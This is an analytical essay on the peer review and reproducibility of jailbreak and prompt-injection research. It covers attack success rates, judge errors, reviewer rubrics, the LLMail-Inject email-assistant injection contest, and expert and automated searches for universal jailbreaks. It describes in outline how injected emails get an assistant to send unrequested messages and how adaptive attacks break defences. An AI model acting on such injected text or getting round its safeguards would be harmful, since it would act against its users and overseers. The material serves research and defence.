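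A programming mistake usually makes an attack weaker, so a low result is a likely sign of one. Repairing only the low results is therefore sensible for somebody building a collection of working attacks. As a test of whether the papers are right, however, it is biased towards confirming them, because the system uses the published number to decide when to keep working. If a paper had exaggerated its success rate, the repair step would push the reproduction towards the exaggerated figure. It doesn't always reach the published figure, and one attack remained 16 points short after the repair.

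Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the authors' code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the papers. The code added about 5 percentage points for two of the attacks but 48.6 for GTA, whose paper reported 100%. A researcher who had only the text of the GTA paper could have obtained about half the published rate and wrongly concluded that the result was false.

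These five are probably not typical, because Fang and colleagues chose mainly recent attacks and those whose results most exceeded the published rates. Across all 30 attacks, the 8 rebuilt from text alone averaged 4.5 points below the published rates, and the other 22 averaged 2.0 points above. Code seems to matter most for complicated attacks, where a paper leaves out many small decisions about formatting and retries.

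### The same attacks on ten target models

Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on ten target models, using the same AdvBench prompts and the same judge, GPT-4o. The average success rate was 78.8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 74.5% for GPT-4o, 29.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.1% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

The averages hide large differences between attacks. Six attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.1, while another succeeded on 94% of the prompts. Half of the attacks never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B, but one reached 82%. The attack that reached 94% on GPT-5.1 reached 100% on Qwen3-14B and 0% on GPT-OSS-120B. The imaginary paper's reviewer was therefore right to ask for a second target model, though two models may still be too few.

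Conclusions about types of attack are less reliable. On GPT-4, attacks that adjust to the target's responses had an average success rate of 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for attacks that generate many candidates and keep the best. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, and the first type averaged 26.8% and the second 50.9%. But the second type includes only five attacks, and two of them, variants from a single paper, scored 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. Without those two, the second type would average about 24% and the order would not reverse.

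A low average also doesn't show that a model is safe, because this is a static test on public prompts that developers may have used in training.

### Reproducible numbers that don't measure safety

Fang and colleagues kept each paper's prompts and judge where they could, so that they could compare their results with the published ones. As a result, a paper's mistakes in choosing prompts or a judge carry over into the reproduction. Another team that repeated the imaginary paper's experiment would again get about 65%, and a team that repeated Nguyen and colleagues' test of the translation attack with the same lenient classifier could expect a similarly inflated rate.

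Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish two ways an attack success rate can mislead. It can differ from the probability it is meant to estimate, for example because the judge mislabels responses, which is measurement error. There can also be a conceptual gap, where even the correct probability is a poor measure of safety. Most jailbreak studies equate refusing harmful requests with being safe, which some researchers dispute. Repeating an experiment reveals random variation but not errors that are the same every time.

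Changing one part of the experiment on purpose is more informative. A team could keep the imaginary paper's 200 responses and have people judge them, or keep the judge and replace the harmless prompts. If the result changes a lot, the original number depended on that choice. Fang and colleagues did this unintentionally when they used GPT-4o to judge three attacks that people had judged in the original papers. The new rates were within 6 points of the old ones, but the attacks had also been rebuilt from text alone, so a more generous judge could have hidden the weakness of a rebuilt attack.

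A failed reproduction is ambiguous because the original result may have been wrong, the new program may contain a mistake, or the model's developer may have fixed the weakness in the meantime. NeurIPS expects researchers to disclose such weaknesses to the developer, who may then fix them, so a correct result may soon stop being reproducible.

### Withheld prompts, vanished models and missing settings

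Safety researchers sometimes have a good reason not to publish everything. Working attack prompts and harmful responses could help people misuse a model, but readers need the responses to check the judge. The NeurIPS checklist covers safeguards for risky releases, and authors can justify withholding code. They can still give the material to reviewers, who must keep it confidential, but a researcher who doubts the result a year later cannot see the material.

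Withholding code may also offer less protection than it used to. Most of the eight attacks that AI agents rebuilt from text alone came close to their published success rates. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make known attacks easier to misuse. To keep an attack from spreading, authors would have to leave out part of the method as well, which would give reviewers less to assess. A compromise is to publish the full results for requests whose answers are already easy to find, as StrongREJECT does, and restrict access to the rest.

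Closed models cause a different problem, because a company can change or retire one without notice, and then nobody can run the experiment again. NeurIPS says other researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results" for closed models, but authors can't guarantee that a company will keep one available. Many judges are also closed models, so they can become unavailable too. Authors can protect their work by saving every response with its date and model version, and by repeating the main experiment on an open model. Others can use the saved responses to check the judge's scoring, but not to test whether the attack would succeed again.

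Missing settings are easier to prevent. Fang and colleagues found that some papers omit how the target model generated its responses, how often the attack retried, or how the software formatted the messages. They suspect these details explain the remaining 16-point shortfall, because the rebuilt attack's main logic already matched the original code. A complete configuration file would have settled the question, and publishing one would seldom give an attacker anything dangerous.

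### Artifact evaluation at security conferences

Many computer security conferences examine code and data separately, in a process called artifact evaluation. A second committee usually does this after the conference has accepted a paper, so a bad result doesn't change the decision. USENIX Security awards separate badges for artifacts that are publicly available, artifacts that work as described, and papers whose main results the committee could reproduce. The Association for Computing Machinery, which runs several security conferences, has similar badges.

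Code submission requirements vary between conferences. ASIACCS, an ACM security conference, required authors to submit code in 2026 unless they had a valid reason not to, but Hicsonmez and colleagues report that it had no process for evaluating the code. Machine learning conferences rely more on volunteers. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) reports that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge became an official NeurIPS track in 2026.

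The first two USENIX badges show that the code exists and runs. The third comes closer to testing a paper's claims, but it only requires the authors' material to reproduce their results. The image defence that Carlini corrected could have earned it, because running the faulty evaluation code would presumably have produced the same impossible accuracy. Evaluators of DataSentinel, the prompt injection detector, could have confirmed that it missed few of the attacks in its paper without being required to devise the new attack that later got past it.

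Evaluators could test more of a jailbreak paper's claim if they also read some of the responses. In the imaginary paper, if they read 50 of the new attack's 65 apparent successes, they would find that about 15 were failures.

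## Journals, paid reviewers and staged review

Reading 50 responses at two minutes each takes less than two hours. But a conference reviewer with four papers due on the same day has little reason to do it, and may have been assigned the paper only because they were available. Several newer review formats change who reads a paper or how much time reviewers spend on it.

### A journal that pays its reviewers

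The Alignment Journal is a new journal for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It accepts submissions all year, and its editors look for reviewers who know the subject of each paper. Authors can suggest reviewers, but editors will usually invite at most one of those suggested. Anyone can volunteer to review a paper listed on the website.

The journal pays its reviewers. Its published plans proposed roughly $500 to $2,000 per review and an average of about $3,000 per paper. One possible schedule starts at $100 plus $20 per page, doubles that for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered in three weeks, would earn $600. An excellent one delivered in two weeks would earn $1,200, plus $300 if the reviewer also wrote a public summary. The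 organisers think $3,000 is reasonable because a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

Every accepted paper appears with such a summary, which the journal originally called a reviewer abstract. It should help people decide whether to read the paper, so it covers caveats and earlier work as well as the findings. The journal suggests 150 to 500 words and asks the reviewer to describe any weakness specifically. Authors don't have to agree with the summary, but they can withdraw the paper if they and the reviewer can't settle on a text.

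For a jailbreak paper, the summary could include a warning that nobody had compared the automated judge with human judges, which readers can't learn from an acceptance alone. But only accepted papers get a summary, so readers of a rejected paper's preprint would not see the warning.

The organisers of ODYSSEY, an alignment conference held in August 2025, tried paying reviewers and publishing summaries. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the summary, which came to about $850 per paper. Authors and reviewers had very little conflict over the summaries, though the organisers had worried that they would fight. The first reports arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slow. The trial had no unpaid group for comparison, and the organisers could not separate the effect of the money from that of the conference's deadlines. When they described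 the trial, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked for their opinions of it.

At the previous year's conference, the organisers assigned papers at random to people who had also submitted papers. According to Proceedings of ILIAD (2025), these reviewers often reviewed work outside their expertise, and the nine papers took more than eight months to come out. ICML's whole process takes about three months.

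MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that it was open for submissions. Its homepage lists work under review, including a paper on approving the actions of misaligned AI agents. The journal is too new to have a record of how many errors its reviewers catch.

The Alignment Journal will also review very little jailbreak research. Under the scope it announced in September 2026, papers should make claims that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. Editors reject benchmark papers without review, along with "attack and defense results that do not engage with theory". The imaginary paper, which reports 65% against 40% on one target model, would not reach a reviewer. A mathematical account of when two attack success rates are comparable would have a better chance, as would a counterexample to a defence's claimed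 guarantee. For most attack and defence papers, the journal is useful mainly as a model that other venues could copy.

### What payment can buy

There is little evidence on whether paying reviewers improves their work. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviews the published randomised experiments on peer review and notes that few studies have tested cause and effect. In one experiment, the medical journal *Critical Care Medicine* offered reviewers $250 in alternating two-week periods. The offer raised the share of invitations that led to a completed review by about 8 percentage points, and reviews arrived about a day sooner. Review quality did not noticeably change, although editors graded only about two-thirds of the reviews.

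Paying reviewers for a specific check might do more. Under the schedule above, a reviewer who labels 100 of a target model's responses earns no more than one who doesn't, unless the editor rates the review excellent. Labelling 100 responses takes a little over three hours, so at $100 an hour it would cost about $330. In the imaginary paper, this check would have exposed the 20 false successes. Confirming that the labels exist is also easier for an editor than grading the quality of a review.

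The money would not cover a whole conference. At ODYSSEY's $850 per paper, reviewing the 40,458 papers in ICLR's 2027 round would cost $34 million, and at $3,000 it would cost $121 million. If one paper in twenty is about safety, reviewing only those would cost $1.7 million to $6.1 million. A conference could pay for reviews in a single subject, but researchers in other subjects might reasonably ask why their papers get less attention.

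### Rolling review without fees

Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) also reviews papers throughout the year, but it doesn't pay reviewers. To be accepted, a paper needs accurate, convincing and clear evidence for its claims, and findings that would interest some of the journal's readers. It doesn't have to be especially novel or important. The Alignment Journal has a stricter standard. A paper there should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

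TMLR's criteria suit jailbreak research well, because many faults in these papers come from claiming too much. Authors can revise during review, so if a reviewer notices that one attack had 392 tries per prompt and the other had one, they can redo the comparison or stop calling their attack better. A defence paper could meet the criteria by claiming only that the defence withstood certain attacks with a certain budget. At NeurIPS, where the decision rests on the original submission, the reviewer has to accept or reject the broader claim.

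The criteria don't help a reviewer catch errors that the paper doesn't reveal, such as the judge's 20 false successes, unless the reviewer asks for the responses and reads some of them.

Reviewers chosen for their expertise are more likely to know when to ask. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) gave this as a reason for switching to rolling submissions in October. When it reviewed all its papers at once for a yearly conference, it found that reviewer assignments depended on availability, not necessarily expertise. It also had to release all decisions together, even if a review was missing or a paper needed more discussion. Editors who know a paper's topic will now choose its reviewers. Authors can still present their work at the conference if the journal accepts it in time.

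For a defence paper, a journal's flexible decision date may matter more than a quick decision. An editor who suspects that the authors tested their defence against attacks that were too weak could wait a month while somebody tries to break it. A conference with a fixed notification date has to decide without that result.

### Ranking summaries before reading papers

A conference with 40,000 submissions can't choose every reviewer by hand. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, propose staged review, which spends a little time on every paper and saves full reviews for the leading ones:

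1. An AI model reads each paper and checks that it is clearly written and free of basic errors of reasoning. It turns back about a fifth of submissions.
2. The AI drafts a short summary with four parts: the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence offered. The authors correct and approve it.
3. Each submission supplies one of its authors as a reader. Readers receive random sets of ten summaries and put them in order, which takes about an hour per set. Twenty different people rank each paper.
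4. The top 30% of all submissions get three full reviews, which check whether each paper delivers what its summary claims. The final ranking combines these reviews with the twenty earlier judgments.

The ranking takes an average of 1.6 hours per submission. Full reviews take three hours each, but they add an average of 2.7 hours per submission because only three papers in ten get them. For ICLR's 2027 round, Arbuzov and colleagues put the total at about 87 working years, compared with 188 for the reviews ICLR had received by early November. The 87 years exclude the half hour authors would spend correcting each summary, which would add eight to ten years.

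In simulations with the 2027 level of review noise, staged review accepted 76% of the papers that belonged in the best quarter. Three full reviews per paper accepted 57%, or 53% with ICLR's four-level scale and its actual number of reviews. The gain comes mostly from averaging. If each judgment has noise v, the average of n independent judgments has a correlation with quality of

1 / √(1 + v/n).

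With v = 4.21, this is 0.65 for three reviews and 0.91 for twenty. The figure for twenty is slightly too high for staged review, because a rank among ten summaries contains a little less information than a score.

The simulation assumes that a person who spends six minutes reading a summary judges a paper about as reliably as a reviewer who reads the whole paper. Nobody has measured whether this is true. Arbuzov and colleagues tested how much their results depend on this assumption, using the lower noise level they had estimated from NeurIPS. Under this assumption, staged review accepted 95.5% of papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%. It still accepted 86% when the summary rankings were three times as noisy as a full review, compared with 74% for three full reviews.

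They also point to a precedent in astronomy, where applicants for time on the ALMA telescope have ranked more than 8,000 of one another's proposals in sets of ten. Their rankings varied about as much as the independent scores of expert panels. But proposals describe future work, so they contain no results that could be wrong.

### What a summary would hide

All twenty readers of the imaginary paper's summary would see the same wrong figure of 65%, so averaging their rankings would not remove the resulting error.

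Staged review could even favour exaggerated results. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 45% of prompts. One paper reports 45%, and the other reports 65% because its judge counted some failed attacks as successes. If readers prefer higher success rates, only the second paper gets full reviews. The full reviewers may then find the error and reject it, but the accurate paper has already been eliminated. Arbuzov and colleagues did not model the checking of claims, so the 76% includes no benefit from catching false results.

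Few of the twenty readers would know what to look for. If one submission in twenty is about safety and readers get random sets, a jailbreak paper would have one safety researcher among its readers on average, and a 36% chance of having none. But random sets also give a rival or a friend of the authors little influence over a paper's position.

A different summary template would make some faults easier to spot. For attack papers, it could require the number of responses per goal for each attack, the success rate of plain requests given the same number of tries, and the judge's error rates measured against human judgments. Even a reader from another field might then notice that one method had 392 tries and another had one. Finding a poorly tuned older attack or a set of near-duplicate prompts would still require reading the full paper, and often examining the data.

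Staged review would save roughly 100 working years, and a small part of it could cover that examination. About 12,100 papers would reach full review, and roughly 600 of them would be about safety if the share is one in twenty. Having people label 400 responses per safety paper would take about 13 hours each, or four working years in total.

### A rubric for attack papers and one for defence papers

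Whoever does the full review needs to know which faults to look for. Xu and colleagues want each research community to write and maintain a public rubric listing the criteria that matter most for accepting a paper in its area. They say a rubric for security defences would differ from one for theory, but they don't write one for jailbreaks. The faults found in published work suggest the following questions for attack papers. Unlike the NeurIPS checklist, this rubric is for reviewers to answer, and each "no" has a consequence.

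| Question about an attack paper | Fault behind the question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Did both attacks get the same number of tries, or does the paper show the full curve? | Generation Exploitation's 89% came from 392 responses per prompt and GCG's 31% from one | Remove the claim that one attack is better |
| Did plain requests get equally many tries? | Plain requests to Llama 2 went from 31% to 83% with 50 tries and a higher temperature | Don't credit the attack with the successes |
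| Did people check the judge separately for each attack and target model? | A judge's errors can favour one attack, as in the imaginary paper | Ask for at least 50 human labels per attack |
| Are the test prompts harmful, distinct and separate from those used to develop the attack? | AdvBench has 24 requests for bomb instructions, and choosing the best of 50 wordings can add 11 points | Ask for results on a cleaned set of new prompts |
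| Did the authors tune the older attack and run it on the same model version? | A rate copied from an earlier paper may describe a model that has since changed | Run it again or drop the comparison |
| Is the gap larger than sampling error? | A 5-point gap on 100 prompts is smaller than its standard error | Call the result a tie |

A paper that claims only to have found a new weakness can skip most of these, but it still needs the human check and the comparison with plain requests.

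Reviewers of a defence paper should ask different questions, because weak attacks and missed successes make a defence look better.

| Question about a defence paper | Fault behind the question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Do the attacks work on the undefended model? | AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence | Disregard the low success rate |
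| Did the authors design attacks against this defence, using full knowledge of how it works? | MELON's measured success rate rose from 0% to 89% under adaptive attack | Reject any general claim of robustness |
| Does the success rate level off as the attacker's budget grows? | All six defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested weakened with further harmful training | Limit the claim to the budget tested |
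| Did people read a random sample of the responses that the judge called failures? | One of Gao's judges missed 94% of real successes | Ask for the sample |
| Did the authors test on prompts that the model and the defence had not seen in training? | Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91% to 34% on new prompts | Treat the public benchmark as practice material |
| Does the paper report how well ordinary tasks still work? | PIGuard cut completed tasks from 74% to 39% | Ask for the figure before judging the defence |
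| Can other people attack the defence? | Choudhary and colleagues could re-test DataSentinel because its authors had released the code | Ask for code or access, at least for reviewers |

A reviewer can answer most of these questions from a well-written paper in a few minutes. The first question about attack papers would have caught the comparison of 89% with 31%. The second question about defence papers would have been less reliable, since DataSentinel could have answered yes. A reviewer would still have to judge whether the authors had tried hard enough.

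Authors would also learn to satisfy the rubric with the least effort, for instance by running one feeble attack of their own design.

Xu and colleagues add that clearer criteria alone would not make a score of 6 mean the same thing in two research areas. To compare scores across the areas, a conference would need a way to link them, such as having reviewers from both areas score the same sample papers.

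To test whether the rubrics help, organisers could plant known faults in jailbreak papers and give the rubrics to a random half of the reviewers. If the rubrics raised the share of reviewers who noticed a fault from 20% to 50%, an experiment with about 40 reviewers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At $300 per review, it would cost about $24,000.

### Rivals, donors and careers

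The people best able to find flaws in a defence have often published a competing one or built their reputation by breaking others. The group is small. Nicholas Carlini, for example, co-wrote the re-tests of 2018, 2020 and 2025. Excluding everyone with an interest in the result would leave reviewers who know less about attacks, so editors may do better to invite a rival, disclose the conflict and add a reviewer without one. The Alignment Journal plans to publish reviewers' names by default when it accepts a paper, which gives reviewers a reason to be fair. The names stay secret if it rejects the paper, and its organisers admit that a reviewer could still unfairly block good work.

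Paying reviewers adds conflicts of interest. Editors who grade reviews decide how much their colleagues earn, and the organisers acknowledge that personal relationships could influence the grades. Complaints about editors can go to a member of the advisory board, who normally has no part in editorial decisions. Donors interested in AI safety provide most of the journal's money, and they may also support some of its authors. Some qualified reviewers can't take the fee, including most staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The journal intends to let them donate the fee to charity, but expects this to be a much weaker incentive.

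Arbuzov and colleagues believe that hiring committees, funders and promotion panels treat an ICLR acceptance as evidence of good work, although they have no data on this. If they are right, a doctoral student with a strong jailbreak paper has a good career reason to prefer ICLR to a new journal with more careful reviewers. The Alignment Journal does not let authors publish the same work elsewhere, which makes the choice harder. It will consider a greatly expanded version of a conference paper, but a few more experiments are not enough. Authors give up less with the Reinforcement Learning Journal, because their paper is published in the journal and presented at the conference.

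Staged review would let authors keep the conference's name on their CVs. It would also be better for newcomers than the submission limits that conferences have begun to set. ICLR's 2027 rule lets authors who have never published at a major venue submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, this rule saved about 4% of reviewing time, and authors who had entered the field in the latest cycle led 76% of the papers it blocked. Under staged review, those papers could compete on equal terms. But if one failed at the summary stage, its authors would receive only the AI's report and an approximate rank, whereas ICLR now gives them about three written reviews.

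## Competitions, re-tests and published refutations

Paid, rolling and staged review all depend on people reading papers carefully, but some claims are easier to test than to judge by reading. For example, if a paper claims that a defence stops prompt injections, organisers can offer a prize to anyone who gets past it. Researchers can also publish corrections to accepted papers that turn out to be wrong, although conferences have few places for them.

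### An email assistant that anyone could attack

Microsoft and two European research institutions ran a prize contest of this kind in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes the rules and results. Participants played an attacker who could email someone with an AI assistant. They succeeded if the email made the assistant send a specific message to a specific address without the user asking for it.

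The first phase had 40 levels, one for each combination of the following:

- Four scenarios. In the first, the assistant summarised two emails, one of them from the attacker. In the last, it searched the mailbox for a topic, so the attacker's email had to rank among the ten most relevant. It also had to make the assistant leak a figure from another email.
- Two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.
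- Five defences: Spotlighting, which marks the emails as untrusted text; a text classifier from Microsoft; TaskTracker, which looks for signs in a model's internal activity that the emails have changed its task; a language model instructed to spot injections; and all four together.

The organisers explained how each defence worked and kept it fixed for the whole phase. After every submission, they told participants which steps had succeeded, and failed attempts carried no penalty. They withheld the system prompt, the name of the assistant's email tool and the assistant's responses. In Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, the overall winner objects to withholding the responses, because a real attacker would practise on their own account and could read everything.

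Teams competed for $10,000 in prizes. They got bonus points for solving a level early and for solving levels that few others solved, so they put effort into attacking the strongest defences. A simple program checked the address and text that the assistant had sent to decide whether an attack had worked, which avoided the errors of judge models. This would be harder in a jailbreak contest, where someone has to decide whether a response is harmful.

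### Few attempts succeed, but many teams do

Over both phases, 839 people made 461,640 submissions, including 208,095 different emails. In the first phase, about 24,400 of the 370,724 submissions got the assistant to send exactly the right message. The defences flagged 21,400 of these, and the other 3,000, or 0.8% of first-phase submissions, succeeded completely.

That 0.8% is a poor measure of security, because participants learned from their failures and needed only one success per level. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore prefer to count teams:

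team success rate = teams that solved a level / teams that tried it.

The table gives this rate for the hardest scenario with GPT-4o-mini. The numbers of attempts are averages over all scenarios. The last column comes from a later test of each detector on the 25,323 first-phase emails that had triggered the email tool.

| Defence | Team success rate | Attempts before a team's first success | Share of pooled attacks detected |
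|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% |
| Instructed language model | 32% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All together | 17% | – | – |

A paper that tested the instructed language model on the pooled attacks could truthfully report that the model missed only 0.6% of them. Yet about a third of the teams that faced it in this scenario got past it. Persistence alone could explain much of the difference. If each otherwise successful email had a 0.6% chance of evading detection, a team that sent 200 of them would have a 70% chance of at least one success. Teams could also adapt to the detector, while most of the pooled attacks had other targets.

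The team success rate also has weaknesses. Strong teams may be more likely to try hard levels, and a rate of 44% among, say, 25 teams would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The average number of attempts leaves out teams that never succeeded, and it varied widely between teams. But the detectors ranked in the same order on all three measures, and the ranking of defences stayed similar among teams that had solved several levels.

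### What the contest adds to a paper's own table

In most defence papers, the people who chose the defence also chose the attacks and decided when to stop testing. In LLMail-Inject, the attackers were hundreds of outsiders who gained only if the defence failed. The result also went against the interests of Microsoft, one of the organisers, because its classifier was the weakest of the three detectors.

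For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and offered another $6,000. They blocked close copies of earlier attacks, updated the detectors and gave the assistant better instructions. Nobody solved a level that combined GPT-4o-mini with all the defences. This supports the specific claim that the combination withstood five weeks of attacks by motivated people who knew how it worked, but it doesn't show which improvement mattered, because the organisers made them all at once. The attacks had also improved. The original text classifier caught 60% of them in the first phase but only 43% in the second.

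The organisers released the submissions, the contest software and everything about the defences except Microsoft's classifier, for which they published the outputs, so other researchers can recalculate the results or replay the attacks on new models. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the attacks on Meta SecAlign, a defended model, and they succeeded 32% of the time, compared with less than 5% on earlier benchmarks. For GPT-5 the rate was 23%, compared with at most 0.2% on other tests of AI agents. These replays are static tests, so they probably still understate the danger, as the adaptive attacks on SecAlign by Nasr and colleagues suggest.

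All 64 levels of the two phases had nearly the same aim, to make an assistant send an email, so a defence that passed might still fail to protect an assistant that can delete files. The prizes came to only about 3.5 cents per submission because nearly everyone worked for nothing. People would probably not do that for hundreds of defence papers a year. A conference could instead pick a few promising defences and enter them in one contest. NeurIPS already runs a competition programme and gives organisers a way to publish their analyses.

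### Measuring robustness in hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that breaks a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to comply with requests about biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for the second.

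AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The two attacks in this comparison worked about equally well, so their success rates would have shown almost no difference between the systems, although the second system took about 40 times as much work to break. Those extra hours may matter a lot to a company that can detect and ban suspicious users.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the AISI team, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". The tester did not really spend the 10 minutes searching, because they already knew a public attack that worked. Attack time also depends on what the tester asks for. Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

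Luck also affects how long it takes to find a jailbreak. If testers were equally likely to find one in any hour of work and searched once on each of two equally robust models, one search would take at least 40 times as long as the other about 5% of the time, and at least ten times as long about 18% of the time. AISI's 40-fold gap is therefore probably real. The gap Davies mentions between two companies' models, 30 minutes versus 5 hours, could more easily be chance, unless several testers got similar results.

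Another problem is that few people have the skill to do this work, and those who do get better at it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours in 2026 to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. That time isn't comparable to the seven hours in the earlier test, because the requests were different and the testers had more experience. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. Outsiders can't repeat the original comparison either, because the AISI report doesn't name the two systems or publish the attacks.

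Automated attacks make results depend less on who does the testing. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built a toolkit that recombines known jailbreak techniques and ran it on four models under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the estimated cost of finding an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every area cost $58. The toolkit found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that one would cost more than $14,000. These prices are easier to compare than hours of expert time, but they apply only to this toolkit. For some models, an expert attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the toolkit did.

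The amount of effort put into testing is informative only alongside the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card mentions over 700,000 GPU hours of searching for universal jailbreaks. To judge robustness from that figure, readers would need to know how many jailbreaks the search found and how quickly.

### A place to publish refutations

Tests like these help before or soon after a paper or model comes out. If someone finds a mistake in an accepted paper later, the conference usually has no procedure for correcting it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that the largest conferences have no editorial board that could withdraw a paper or attach a correction, and cannot make authors do either.

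Critics can post a public comment at ICLR, write a blog post or try a smaller journal, but few people may notice. One critique of a well-known paper on why image classifiers are easy to fool has about 2% as many citations as the paper. In another case, a researcher found that a new training method looked better than the standard one only because the standard one was badly tuned. The researcher reported the mistake only on Twitter, believing that the field would not value a publication about it. Jailbreak papers also compare new attacks with badly tuned older ones.

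Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to review critiques in a separate track, present them alongside other papers and link each one to the work it criticises. The original authors would have a chance to respond. Reviewers would apply four criteria:

- The critique is correct and rigorous, with evidence that others can check.
- It concerns a central claim, method or assumption, not a minor detail.
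- It is constructive and discusses the research, not the researchers.
- It matters, which depends on how influential the original work is and how much the critique changes what people believe.

As an example, they critiqued a paper that ICLR 2025 had selected for a talk. The paper is about how language models choose their next word, not about safety. They re-examined its evidence, ran further experiments with its code, and concluded that the evidence did not support its main claim. The example shows that critics can do this work when authors release their code, but it comes from people arguing for the track, who ask readers to treat it mainly as an illustration.

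Critics of the idea fear that it would reward nit-picking and feuds between research groups. The criteria would let reviewers reject petty submissions, but a hostile critique can still be correct. In a small field, the best-qualified reviewers may also be friends or rivals of the people being criticised. Researchers could also look for easy targets, since refuting a weak but widely cited defence would be a quick way to get published. Such a refutation would still be useful if the defence really is weak and people rely on it.

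Refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention one that initially claimed a defence for image classifiers was not robust, but its authors later found errors in their experiments and had to revise their claims. A premature refutation could do more harm with a conference's approval than in a blog post, so the researchers it criticises need time to check it.

Another objection is that conferences already accept refutations, which is partly true of safety research. ICML published the 2018 re-test of nine image defences, and NeurIPS published Chouldechova and colleagues' criticism of the comparison between 89% and 31%. But these papers made a broad argument or overturned many results at once. Suppose someone re-read the imaginary paper's responses and wrote a short, correct note showing that the judge had miscounted 20 of them. Ordinary reviewers would probably reject it for lack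 of novelty. The proposed track might also reject it, unless the imaginary paper had become influential. A comment next to the paper seems more suitable for small corrections, as long as readers see it.

A panel at NeurIPS 2025, *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*, discussed the proposal. No major machine learning conference appears to have adopted it by December 2026.

### Reproductions at NeurIPS

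The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began at ICLR in 2018 as an invitation to repeat published experiments. It is now an official track at NeurIPS, the first time it has had that status at a major machine learning conference, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*. Accepted papers are due to be presented in Sydney between 6 and 13 December 2026.

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment. The journal TMLR must first accept a reproduction, and the challenge's organisers then briefly check whether it fits the track. The papers remain TMLR publications and don't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. NeurIPS welcomes failed reproductions as much as successful ones, which matters because authors otherwise have little reason to write up the failures.

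The track covers work published in leading machine learning venues since 2025. A reproduction of MELON, a prompt injection defence from ICML 2025, would qualify, but one of Generation Exploitation would not because that paper dates from 2023, even though later papers may still use its numbers. The track also covers studies of whether a result holds in new settings, so a team could test MELON against stronger attacks as well as repeat its original experiments.

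Few of the reproductions that TMLR certifies are about safety, and neither of the two described here is about jailbreaks. In August 2025, TMLR certified a reproduction of a study on whether AI agents can share resources sustainably (TMLR, 2025). In June 2026, it gave the same certification to a paper on hidden triggers planted in an image-recognition model (TMLR, 2026).

In the summer of 2026, the AI company Hugging Face ran a much faster effort, inviting people to reproduce ICML papers with coding agents. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days, about a third as many as were in ICML's main track. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers. In 23%, at least one claim was contradicted or in dispute.

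Hugging Face's rules gave as many points for fully disproving a claim as for fully reproducing it, so participants had no reason to favour the authors. Separate teams reached conflicting conclusions on 242 papers, and some supposed refutations turned out to be wrong. But participants also found real mistakes, including a faulty theorem about robustness, and some authors have begun to correct their papers.

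### Cost, speed and the claims each format can test

| Format | Cost | Time to a public result | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest such as LLMail-Inject | $16,000 in prizes, plus the organisers' work and unpaid attackers | About six months from opening to the first paper | A defence holds against motivated outsiders |
| Expert attack, as at AISI | Minutes to hours of rare expertise per model | Days, if the testers may publish | A safeguard makes attacks take more effort |
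| Automated attack, as at FAR.AI | From $24 to over $14,000 of simulated attacker spending | Probably weeks | One model is harder to break than another with the same tools |
| Refutation paper | Often months of work with little reward | At least one round of conference review | Almost any, including unfair comparisons and bad definitions |
| Reproducibility Challenge | A full study and a journal review | When TMLR accepts it, with a talk or poster up to 17 months later | A result can be repeated or extended |
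| Hugging Face's mass reproduction | About $19,000 in computing credits and prizes, or $9 per paper | 19 days | A result that a coding agent can check cheaply |

The last cost is based on Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, which offered $20 in credits to each of 750 participants and $4,000 in prizes. This cost excludes what people spent on their own AI agents.

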